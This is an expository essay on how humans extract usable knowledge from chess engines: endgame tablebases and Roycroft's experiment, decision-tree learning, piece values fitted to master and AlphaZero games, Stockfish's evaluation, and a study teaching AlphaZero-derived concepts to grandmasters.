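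The two experts who saw phases agreed on none of the boundaries. This is only weak evidence that the phases are imaginary, because the experts had just one line of play to study. Roycroft had also enclosed his own five-phase description of another ending, which may have encouraged them to look for phases. The expert who chose moves 5, 24 and 60 said that people invent phases when they translate such play for humans, "but are they really there?" This expert suspected that no organised pattern would tell a player which manoeuvre comes next, but still thought that teachers should devise patterns, "real or imaginary".

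A more useful result in the same reply is that the computer had found only one position, apart from mirror images, that is a draw with White to move but a loss for Black with Black to move. From this the expert inferred that Black's only lasting defence was a set-up that Giambattista Lolli had described in the eighteenth century, with perhaps a few positions leading to it. A player can remember to keep Black out of Lolli's position even without understanding the rest of the win.

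### Roycroft's experiment

Roycroft was a strong player but not a master, and had spent his life studying endgames. He had already learned to play a rook against a knight so well that he played every move perfectly when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a table. For the new experiment, he chose two bishops against a knight because he expected it to be too complex for an unaided specialist to master.

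He began in October 1984, first preparing with very little access to the table and then playing against it. Before a second test, he could consult it as much as he liked. For any position, it showed every best move and the number of moves left, but he had to compare positions himself to learn what the best moves had in common.

Michie and Hayes-Michie report that Roycroft mastered at least part of the ending but could not master all of it. His description of the longest win suggests what made the ending difficult.

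| Phase | Approximate length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 12 moves | White frees a trapped king or bishop |
| 2 | 14 moves | White forces Black out of the centre and into the 1851 defence |
| 3 | 8 moves | White drives the black king out of that defence |
| 4 | Over 20 moves | Black tries to set up the defence again and ends up at the edge |
| 5 | 12 moves | White wins the knight |

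Most of the phases have a goal that a player can recognise on the board. Roycroft called the fourth phase "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could say what Black wanted and how the phase ended, but that gives White little help in choosing the moves in between.

### The human window

Michie used such endings to study when people can use a machine's knowledge. He distinguished knowledge that a person can understand from knowledge that a person can carry out. The rules of chess, with the instruction to search every line to the end, are easy to understand, but nobody can carry out the search. Anyone could look up a move in a printed table, as in a telephone directory, without learning why the move is good.

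Some programs fall between these extremes, storing some rules and doing some calculation. For example, a program might store the rule "drive the king to the edge" and search a few moves ahead for a way to do it. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. The width of this range depends on the ending and on how much people can remember and calculate.

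Michie's concern went beyond chess. Van Emden and Vellino retell the story of a Dutch steelworks that put a rolling mill under computer control, with human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they interfered when it was working properly, and after learning not to, they failed to step in when they should have. Michie wanted programs whose workings an expert could follow, and chess endings were a convenient place to try to build them.

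### Decision trees from endgame positions

Ross Quinlan tried to get rules from endgame positions automatically. His program, ID3, took positions with known results and a list of questions about them, and built a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. At each step it chose the question that most reduced the uncertainty about the result, measured in bits as

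H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of lost positions. In an invented example, five of ten positions are lost, so H is 1. Asking whether the knight is pinned separates out four positions, all lost. Only one of the other six is lost, which gives them an H of 0.65. The average uncertainty is now 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, so the question has gained 0.61 bits. ID3 would prefer it to any question that gained less, even one that made more sense to a chess player.

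In 1986 Quinlan described a set of 1.4 million endgame positions and 49 yes-or-no questions for classifying them. A correct decision tree had only about 150 nodes, but a player would still have to memorise 150 questions and verdicts with no theme connecting them. Stephen Muggleton, in a chapter included with Michie and Hayes-Michie's report, writes that experts found Quinlan's trees completely incomprehensible, although they were correct and ran up to a hundred times faster than the usual methods.

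Alen Shapiro and Niblett had an expert divide the problem first. In Shapiro's work on a rook against a pawn one step from promotion, the expert split it into nine small questions on four levels, each with its own tree. By Muggleton's account, Shapiro needed an average of only six examples per tree, and people could read the results. But a person had to supply the structure, which is much of what one would want to learn from the table.

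Muggleton tried to automate part of that work for the first phase of Roycroft's ending, in which White frees a bishop trapped in the corner. His program used four questions, such as whether White can take the knight, and four actions, such as bringing the king closer. From 13 short sequences of play, it produced a strategy with five states and a small tree for each. Roycroft found it intuitively right, and the state with the most examples covered the positions he had found hardest to describe. But the questions and the first six sequences came from Roycroft's commentary. The program organised an expert's knowledge of the part of the ending that was easiest to describe, and found no new knowledge in Thompson's table.

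### Nunn's books and what made rules possible

John Nunn, the grandmaster who annotated Deep Blue's games, had more success by working through the tables himself. He published *Secrets of Rook Endings* in 1992, *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* in 1994 and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings* in 1995. He used the tables to find critical positions, including those where each side would rather the other had to move, and explained them in terms of plans and typical mistakes. He could organise the endings with rook and pawn against rook by the pawn's square.

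Queen against rook is a teachable ending because the attacker has a known position to aim for. François-André Philidor analysed it in the eighteenth century, with White's king on c6 and queen on a5 against Black's king on b8 and rook on b7. If it is Black's turn, the rook soon has to move away from its king, and the queen wins it with a series of checks. If it is White's turn, the queen checks on e5 and a1 and then returns to a5, which reaches the same position with Black to move. A player can memorise this and calculate the rest. Reaching the position against the table's best defence is harder, but Browne's two attempts suggest that study helps.

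Players seem able to find rules for an ending when they can recognise intermediate goals and calculate from one to the next. The anonymous expert on the queen against two bishops thought the best players could foresee hardly more than a tenth of the 70 moves. In Roycroft's fourth phase, recognisable goals are more than 20 moves apart, and in the 243-move win they are apparently much further apart. Pawns help players see progress because they only move forward.

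Winning play is also easier to explain if it does not have to be the fastest. A player needs a rule that keeps the win and makes progress within 50 moves, and can ignore whether a move wins in 31 or 32. Perfect play seems mysterious partly because people try to explain differences that do not affect the result.

The tables have not replaced this kind of explanation. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (2)* (2026) describes a game from that year in which Valery Golubenko had a queen and pawn against a queen. His opponent held the draw for 37 moves, then missed the only move that kept it and faced mate in 47. In *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)*, Golubenko gives the table's distance to mate after each move, with a blank where the position is a draw. To explain why the game stayed drawn for so long, he had to analyse the ending himself.

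### Whether a short rule exists

Strictly speaking, all these endings have a short rule, because the rules of chess and the five steps for working backwards fit on a page and generate the whole table. But the endings lack a short rule that a person can carry out. Whether one exists depends partly on the person, since a player with a better memory or deeper calculation could use rules that are useless to others.

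Whether a rule can always keep the win also depends on the position. Once someone has fixed the questions a rule may include, its maximum length and how far the player can calculate, the existence of such a rule is a mathematical fact. A researcher can check any proposed rule against the table. But if a search with one set of questions fails, better questions might still work.

A failed search for simple structure in an ending is weak evidence that there is none. Muggleton describes how Paterson applied a clustering program to a much easier ending, king and pawn against king. The aim was to divide it into meaningful parts, but the parts meant nothing to experts. Yet players have long had a short rule for many of these positions. If the pawn is not on an edge file and has not crossed the middle of the board, White wins by getting the king to any of three neighbouring squares two rows in front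 of the pawn. Since the program missed this simple structure, the people who found none in two bishops against a knight may also have missed something. A usable rule for the longest wins is unlikely because they lack recognisable goals, but nobody has shown that there isn't one.

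## Turning engine preferences into piece values and rules of thumb

For most of the game, chess players rely on adding up the pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to the Modenese School of the eighteenth century. They let a player judge an exchange of pieces in seconds. Researchers have since derived such values from engines' games and scores, summarizing a very large number of engine preferences in a few numbers.

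### Kaufman's values from master games

Before that, Larry Kaufman, then an international master, derived values from human games. In a 1999 article he remarked that it would be surprising if such different pieces were all worth a whole number of pawns. He started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300. He picked out games with a particular imbalance, such as a rook against a knight, and calculated how far each side performed above or below its ratings. The imbalance had to last three full moves, so a capture in the middle of an exchange did not count.

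He converted rating differences into pawns by comparing imbalances that differed by one pawn. Suppose, with invented figures, that players with a rook against a knight and one pawn perform 60 points above their ratings, and players with a rook against a knight and two pawns perform 20 points below theirs. Performance would match rating three quarters of the way from one pawn to two, so the rook would be worth a knight and 1¾ pawns.

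Kaufman valued a knight or a bishop at 3¼ pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9¾, and added half a pawn for having both bishops. A single bishop and a knight were equal to within a fiftieth of a pawn, so the bishop's reputation as the better piece came entirely from the advantage of having both. The values matched his statistics to within about an eighth of a pawn in nearly every case he tested. This accuracy is for averages over at least 200 games, so we can infer little from it about any one position.

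He also found that a piece's value depends on what else is on the board. Players sometimes deliberately give up a rook for a knight or bishop, which they call giving up "the exchange". The table shows how many pawns make up for the loss.

| Queens and rooks | Opponent lacks the bishop pair | Opponent has the bishop pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | 1¾ | 1.15 |
| None traded | 1½ | 1 |
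| Queens and one pair of rooks traded | Slightly over 2 | About 1½ |

Kaufman used this to reassess a 1994 game in which Kasparov gave up a rook for a knight against Alexei Shirov without getting a pawn in return. By the average, Kasparov lost nearly two pawns' worth of material, which had seemed too much to Kaufman. But the queens, the other rooks and most of the pawns were still on the board, so Kaufman now put the loss at about a pawn and a quarter and judged the sacrifice at least reasonable.

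### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, wanted piece values for versions of chess that hardly anyone had played. They trained AlphaZero separately under the normal rules and each of nine altered sets. AlphaZero then played 10,000 games against itself in each version at about one second per move, with some randomness in the first 20 plies to vary the games.

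They then predicted the result of a game from a position in it, using only the difference in the number of each piece:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

Here "knights" means the number of knights the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other pieces are counted the same way. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A computer finds the weights that minimize the average of (actual result − predicted result)². Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

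| Version | Change to the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | Players may not castle | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
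| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from their third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

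The large changes in piece values come from changes in the pawn's strength, because the pawn is the unit of measurement. When pawns can move sideways, they become stronger, and a queen drops from 9.5 pawns to 5.92. The queen is still worth a little over three knights, as in classical chess. Tomašev and colleagues had also noticed the pawn's greater strength in the games, where AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or a bishop for two pawns.

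The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Slower pawns ought to be weaker, which should raise the other pieces' values, but in the one-square version the knight, bishop and rook came out slightly lower. Without margins of error, nobody can tell whether this is due to the rules or the sample. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the new values are probably about right because the same method gives familiar values for classical chess. That is a good check on the method, but it could miss errors of a few tenths of a pawn. They also warn against treating the values as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games.

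### A small fit and a misleading exchange

An invented example with only pawns and knights shows how such a fit works. It has equal numbers of three kinds of position.

| Difference in material | Average result | Prediction fitted to the first two rows | Prediction fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pawn ahead | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One knight ahead | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One knight ahead, three pawns behind | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

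With only the first two kinds of position, the fit is exact. The pawn's weight is 0.100 and the knight's is 0.310, since tanh(0.100) is 0.10 and tanh(0.310) is 0.30. A knight is therefore worth 3.1 pawns. Including the third kind changes the best weights to 0.089 and 0.314, which makes a knight worth 3.5 pawns. The value changes because the sample contains more positions in which a knight faces three pawns, even though the players and the rules are the same.

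Adding up values also fails when pieces affect each other's worth. Kaufman's example is common in beginners' games. Early in the opening, White's knight and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, which Black defends with a rook and the king. The knight takes the pawn, the rook takes the knight, the bishop takes the rook and the king takes the bishop. White has given up a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn. By the traditional count, each side loses six points. With the values from AlphaZero's games, White gains 5.63 + 1 = 6.63 and loses 3.33 + 3.05 = 6.38, which puts White a quarter of a pawn ahead.

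Kaufman puts Black ahead by a pawn and a quarter. Black still has both bishops, and White doesn't. All the other rooks and queens remain, so White's extra rook partly duplicates what other pieces can do. Rooks also need open files, and almost every pawn is still on the board. Each of these facts involves several pieces at once, so fixed values for single pieces can't include it. AlphaZero's network takes the whole board as input and can account for such facts, but the fit leaves them out.

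One remedy is to add terms, as Kaufman did for the bishop pair. An analyst on Lichess extended a similar fit to arbitrary imbalances, but noted that a more complex model needs more data. A more complex model is also harder to remember. Kaufman suggested raising a knight's value by a sixteenth of a pawn and lowering a rook's by an eighth for each pawn above five on its side, but called this too complicated for practical play.

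### Values by square and by structure

A piece's worth also depends on where it stands. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, took more than 2,000 grandmaster games, had Stockfish score every position, and trained a small network to predict the score from a single piece's colour, type and square. They converted scores into winning chances with

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−c/4</sup>)

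where c is the score in pawns, so a lead of one pawn means a 64 per cent chance.

Many of the results match what chess teachers say. White's knights do worst in the corners a1 and h1, and do better as they approach the enemy side. Pawns gain value once they cross the fourth rank, and rook's pawns do well on the fifth.

Gupta and colleagues gave each piece the score of the whole position, so their table doesn't show how much moving a knight to f5 raises White's chances. If players who are already winning find it easier to get a knight to f5, the square will look good even if the knight adds little. Gupta and colleagues also write that pawns on the sixth rank are especially strong with another pawn behind them on the fifth. This is sound advice, but it can't have come from the network, which receives one piece at a time and so can't detect whether one pawn supports another.

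Tang and colleagues measured a piece's value more directly, by removing it:

value of a piece = score of the position − score without the piece

They had Stockfish 17 do this for about 12 million pieces in grandmaster games from 2023, then trained networks to predict the results. One example compares two positions with a black bishop on g7. In the first, white pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block the bishop's diagonal, and the network given the whole board predicts a value of 453 centipawns. In the second, the diagonal is open and the bishop is key to Black's attack on c3, and the predicted value is 950. A network given only the piece and its square predicts 539 for both bishops. The advice to put a bishop on g7 therefore leaves out the condition that makes it good, an open diagonal.

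Removing one piece at a time still misses some interactions between pieces. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* captures more of them by averaging over many combinations of removed pieces. In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's winning chances, on a scale from 0 to 1, while White's free rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 has a value that favours Black, because it blocks checkmates that White would have in several of the altered positions. These averages include many positions that could never arise in the game, so they don't measure the effect of removing a piece from the current position.

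### How much of an evaluation the values explain

Tomašev and colleagues do not say how much of the variation in results their six weights explain, but Tang and colleagues report the errors in their predictions. Their network given only the piece and its square missed Stockfish's figure by 78 centipawns on average, and the one given the whole board missed it by 65. The typical pawn in the same data was worth about 154 centipawns, so even the better network is often wrong by a large part of a pawn. On games by Magnus Carlsen, which include many fast ones, the errors were 83 and 73 centipawns.

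The fitted piece values also depend on how errors are measured. According to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, McGrath and colleagues fitted piece values to AlphaZero's output by minimising absolute errors, because squared errors gave weights that were systematically too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both measures on Stockfish and found that squared errors gave only slightly lower values.

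The choice of what to measure affects the values much more. Tang and colleagues used their piece removals to calculate general values of 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. They suspect the queen's value is so low because Stockfish's score now reflects winning chances. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is already close to losing, so losing a queen instead can't make the result much worse. The S-shaped curve in the AlphaZero fit accounts for this. In the small example above, a piece with 9.5 times the pawn's weight of 0.100 would raise the predicted result to 0.74, only 7.4 times the pawn's effect.

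### What Stockfish lost with its hand-written evaluation

Until 2023, Stockfish still contained an evaluation that people could read as rules. Its mobility term counted the safe squares each piece could move to. Another term rewarded passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on the way to promotion. Others gave a bonus for a rook on an open file or a knight on a good central square, penalised isolated and doubled pawns, and counted threats against the king. Most terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two according to the material left.

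The developers had not updated this code since they introduced the neural network in 2020. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the code made up roughly a quarter of the program but was still used only for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. In a test of 100,000 games, the version without it won 24,916 and lost 25,592, a difference of about two rating points. In Stockfish 16.1, a second, smaller network took over the nearly decided positions. The project's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the old evaluation about 250 rating points below the neural one.

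Removing the classical evaluation hardly changed how Stockfish played, but the program no longer had a line that a teacher could point to. A programmer can print every weight in the network, but a single weight has no meaning in chess terms because its effect depends on the other weights and on the position. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user called the network a black box and missed having an evaluation whose settings people could adjust. The old versions remain available, and another user found that Stockfish 16 was still a strong engine with its network removed. That version's rules are still useful to study, but they describe how a weaker engine than the current Stockfish plays.

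The old terms were also less like reasons than they looked. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that experts wrote the concepts, and the project then tested and tuned them in large numbers of games. The idea of a bonus for a rook on an open file came from chess knowledge, but its size was the number of centipawns with which Stockfish won most often, given its other terms and its search.

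### Piece values as reasons

A piece value summarises how games with given material ended when certain players played them. It predicts results on average but doesn't explain why the pieces did better. Learners still usually treat it as a reason, as in "Don't give up a bishop and a knight for a rook and a pawn, because the bishop and knight are worth more."

Kaufman and his editor, Dan Heisman, agree that the exchange on f7 leaves White worse off but disagree about why. Other writers had explained this by saying that White trades off developed pieces. Kaufman calls that explanation almost totally wrong, because Black's exposed king roughly makes up for White's lost time, and attributes the disadvantage to the material traded. Heisman answers that White's king is in more danger than Black's and that White has lost two or three moves. Statistics can't settle the disagreement, because White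 would score badly under either explanation.

Kaufman's half-pawn bonus for having two bishops held up in tests in the engines Rybka and Komodo, but his explanation for it did not. He argued that two knights, or a knight and a bishop, are partly redundant because they can guard the same squares, whereas two bishops never do. If so, an engine should play better with a penalty for every such redundancy. By 2018, he reported that this worked for rooks and queens but not for knights and bishops. A second knight's redundancy was worth less than a hundredth of a pawn.

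Knowing the reason for a piece's value helps a player see when that value will change. Kaufman values a pawn on the edge of the board about 15 per cent below other pawns and explains that it can capture in only one direction. From this explanation, but not from the figure alone, a player can work out that the pawn recovers its value by capturing towards the centre. Other advice drawn from engines, such as advancing a rook's pawn in chess or invading a corner early in Go, also loses information when people repeat the move without its conditions.

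### Whether engine values suit human players

The piece values from AlphaZero's games are close to the ones people already used. *Notes on Material Imbalances* (2013) quotes a set from Howard Staunton's nineteenth-century *Handbook* in which the knight is worth 3.05 pawns, the same as in AlphaZero's set.

| Values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
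| Staunton's *Handbook* | 3.05 | 3.50 | 5.48 | 9.94 |
| Kaufman, 1999, from master games | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Kaufman, 2012, for human players | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 10 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, from AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

A learner would make mostly the same exchanges using any of these rows. But Kaufman wrote in 2012 that the best values for people differ somewhat from those for computers, and there are good reasons to expect this, since a piece's value depends on what its owner can do with it. Tang and colleagues cite the teacher Jeremy Silman's point that knights become more dangerous in fast games because their moves are hard to follow under time pressure. An extra pawn may also be worth less to someone who can't convert it into a win. That would fit Kaufman's higher values for the knight, bishop and queen, but not his lower value for the rook.

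Relying too much on material can mislead engines too. In a 2008 game that Klein describes, the engine Rybka was ahead in material against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, but the pawns were locked and its rooks had no open lines. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it evaluated its extra material as an advantage, and it eventually lost. Piece values from a stronger engine would not have helped, because they are also averages and would have overrated the rooks in this position.

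Researchers could test whether a superhuman engine's piece values suit human play by fitting the same formula separately to games by beginners, club players, grandmasters and engines, then checking which values best predict the results of new games at each level. If AlphaZero's values predicted club results as well as values fitted to club players' games, a learner could safely use them. If they did worse, the learner would need values from players of similar strength, even though those players understand the game less well.

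## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The piece values that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's games were close to ones that players already used. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its network for concepts without specifying them in advance, kept the ones that seemed useful and new, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four did better on a second set of puzzles than on the first. But the study had no control group, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

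### Directions that separate preferred lines from rejected ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". To qualify, it must help a person or program solve a task and contain nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network stores a concept as a direction in one layer's activations, given by a list of weights v like those of a linear probe. The weighted sum v·z of a position's activations z measures how strongly the concept is present.

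The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* needed a known answer for each position, so they could not find concepts that people don't already know. Schut and colleagues instead compared lines of play from AlphaZero's search. From any position, the search produces one preferred line and many rejected ones. If a concept is the reason for the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

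The researchers distinguish static concepts, which one can find in a single position, from dynamic ones, which take a sequence of positions to show. Having both bishops is static, while a plan to bring the pieces over to the other wing is dynamic. They used static concepts only to check the method against known answers. To find new dynamic concepts, they solved this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

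Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t plies into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ for those t plies into a rejected line, and T for the length of the lines. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values makes the vector sparse, meaning that most weights are zero and the direction depends on few activations. The problem is also convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

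Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The concept should then be weaker along the line AlphaZero prefers, so the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily.

An invented example with only two activations shows how the comparisons determine the direction.

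| Point in the line | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 ply | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| After 2 plies | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

As printed, the constraint allows every weight to be zero, which also gives the smallest possible sum, so a useful solution needs a minimum gap between the lines. With a gap of 1, the weights must satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + 4v₂ ≥ 1. The weights (0.6, 0.1) satisfy both, and their absolute values add up to 0.7. The best solution is (0.5, 0), with a sum of 0.5. It gives no weight to the second activation, which is lower in the preferred line after one ply and higher after two.

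Adding another rejected line can change the best weights. If its activations after one ply are (3, 0), the difference from the preferred line is (0, 2), so the first activation can't separate the two, and the best weights become (0.75, 0.5). Schut and colleagues add such comparisons by including rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. They hope this removes noise and makes one vector less likely to mix several concepts.

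Finding a vector is weak evidence of a concept, because a layer can have far more activations than there are constraints on the vector. One of the two layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations. A line of 20 plies, compared with rejected lines that branch off at 15 different points, gives about 300 constraints at most. Some vector will nearly always satisfy these, whether or not the network treats it as a unit. Many candidates will therefore fit only the position they came from, which is why the researchers needed filters.

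### Teaching a weaker copy of the network

The first filter keeps a concept only if another program can learn it from examples. To find examples, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search on many positions and kept those where the concept's vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one at every step. They call these positions prototypes.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, saved during training. It had to play chess reasonably well without having learned the concept, so the researchers chose the latest version whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

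A weak network may improve after training on any positions that a strong one has labelled, so Schut and colleagues trained some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. These students improved much less than those trained on a concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through the prototypes, students reached a level on that concept that would have taken ordinary self-play between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps.

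This is good evidence that the prototypes are useful lessons, but weaker evidence that each set teaches one distinct idea. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may partly be better training material in general, because they all came from a search for difficult positions, where the final AlphaZero and a version rated 75 points lower chose different moves.

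### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. This number, the rank, roughly measures how much variety a layer represents.

| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
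|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layers 19 and 23, the network's representations of AlphaZero's games have a rank 3 to 5 per cent higher than those of human games, so the researchers looked for concepts there. The two sets hardly differ in rank at the input, which suggests that the gap does not come from more varied positions in AlphaZero's games.

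They then tested each concept vector for novelty. They calculated a list of building blocks from each set of games, ordered by how much of the variation each block accounts for, and tried to rebuild the vector from the first k blocks in each list. The novelty score is the error with the human building blocks minus the error with AlphaZero's. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1 and the first human building block is (1, 0), the closest rebuilt vector is (0.6, 0), and the squared error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's first building block is (0, 1), the squared error is 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's building blocks gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

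A high score means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. People may not know the idea, but they may also know it and avoid it, or rarely reach positions where it applies. The test may also favour AlphaZero slightly, because the researchers found the vectors using positions from its games. They chose a numerical measure because they expected any verbal judgement of novelty to be subjective, since a description in ordinary words will always resemble some existing idea. This is true, but it means that nobody can refute the claim of novelty by observing that a concept sounds familiar, so the claim rests mainly on the score.

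### The grandmaster study

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) named the four players in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Vladimir Kramnik is a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh won the title in 2024. Hou Yifan is a former women's world champion, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave is a former world champion in blitz, a form of chess with only a few minutes per player.

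Each player received puzzles from three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set of concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, giving a move and an account of their thinking.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's preferred line and some variations from its search.
3. The player solved new puzzles from the same concepts, about four for each.

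Schut and colleagues expected the players to analyse the positions in great depth but gave them a fixed amount of time to absorb the concepts. They suggest that unlimited time might have led to deeper insights. They divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, so the players had to notice any common idea themselves.

According to the paper, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, though this seems to count the first-phase puzzles twice. In the published scores, which are anonymous, three players solved 24 different puzzles each and the fourth solved 31. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

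| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the first player. The other three players' combined score rose from 33 to 49 per cent.

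The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and said that some moves were new or unnatural. One player found a puzzle very complicated and did not know what to do. After seeing the solution, a player commented that the idea was very nice but hard to spot. Such remarks from players of this strength are good evidence that the moves surprised them and made sense afterwards, but little evidence of whether they could use the ideas again.

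### The bishop move to g5

One published puzzle comes from the opening. White has to choose a ninth move, and the grandmaster who tried it put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Its line continues as follows:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop retreats to e3 | Castles on the king's side |
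| 11 | Knight takes a knight on d4 | Pawn takes the knight |
| 12 | Queen takes the pawn | Knight to g4, letting a bishop attack the queen |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight on g4 | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes the bishop | |

After move 10, the position is the same as if White had played the bishop to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. On move 13 White gives up the queen. Over the whole line White gets a knight, a bishop and a pawn for it, which are worth about two points less than a queen by the traditional count. White doesn't win the material back or force checkmate soon afterwards, but continues to bring out pieces.

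Schut and colleagues explain that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White is better despite the missing queen. With the pawn still on h7, White would be lost. This comparison is a strong test of the explanation, because moving one pawn reverses the evaluation. It shows why AlphaZero's move order matters in this line, though White may have other reasons to provoke the pawn move. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog, says that advancing Black's f-pawn is weaker with the h-pawn on h6. If White plays the bishop to e3 immediately, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position.

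A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2 on move 21, and five moves later pushes a pawn to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. Most players would be reluctant to push this pawn because it shields White's king on b1. White then sacrifices another pawn and a knight to open lines, and ends up better. The grandmaster missed the queen move at first, but after studying the solution explained that it controls e4, protects f4 and prepares the later pawn push, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

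This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept in the first phase and two of four in the third.

### Words for a concept without a name

Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive aims, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description is their own interpretation, because the method produced only a vector and a set of positions. They say that it may not fully capture the concept and that it may not be immediately clear what the examples have in common.

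The description fits both puzzles, but it would also fit a large share of good chess moves. The researchers label another concept, roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board. In the example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The label describes what White does, but it doesn't help a player know when to break off a promising attack.

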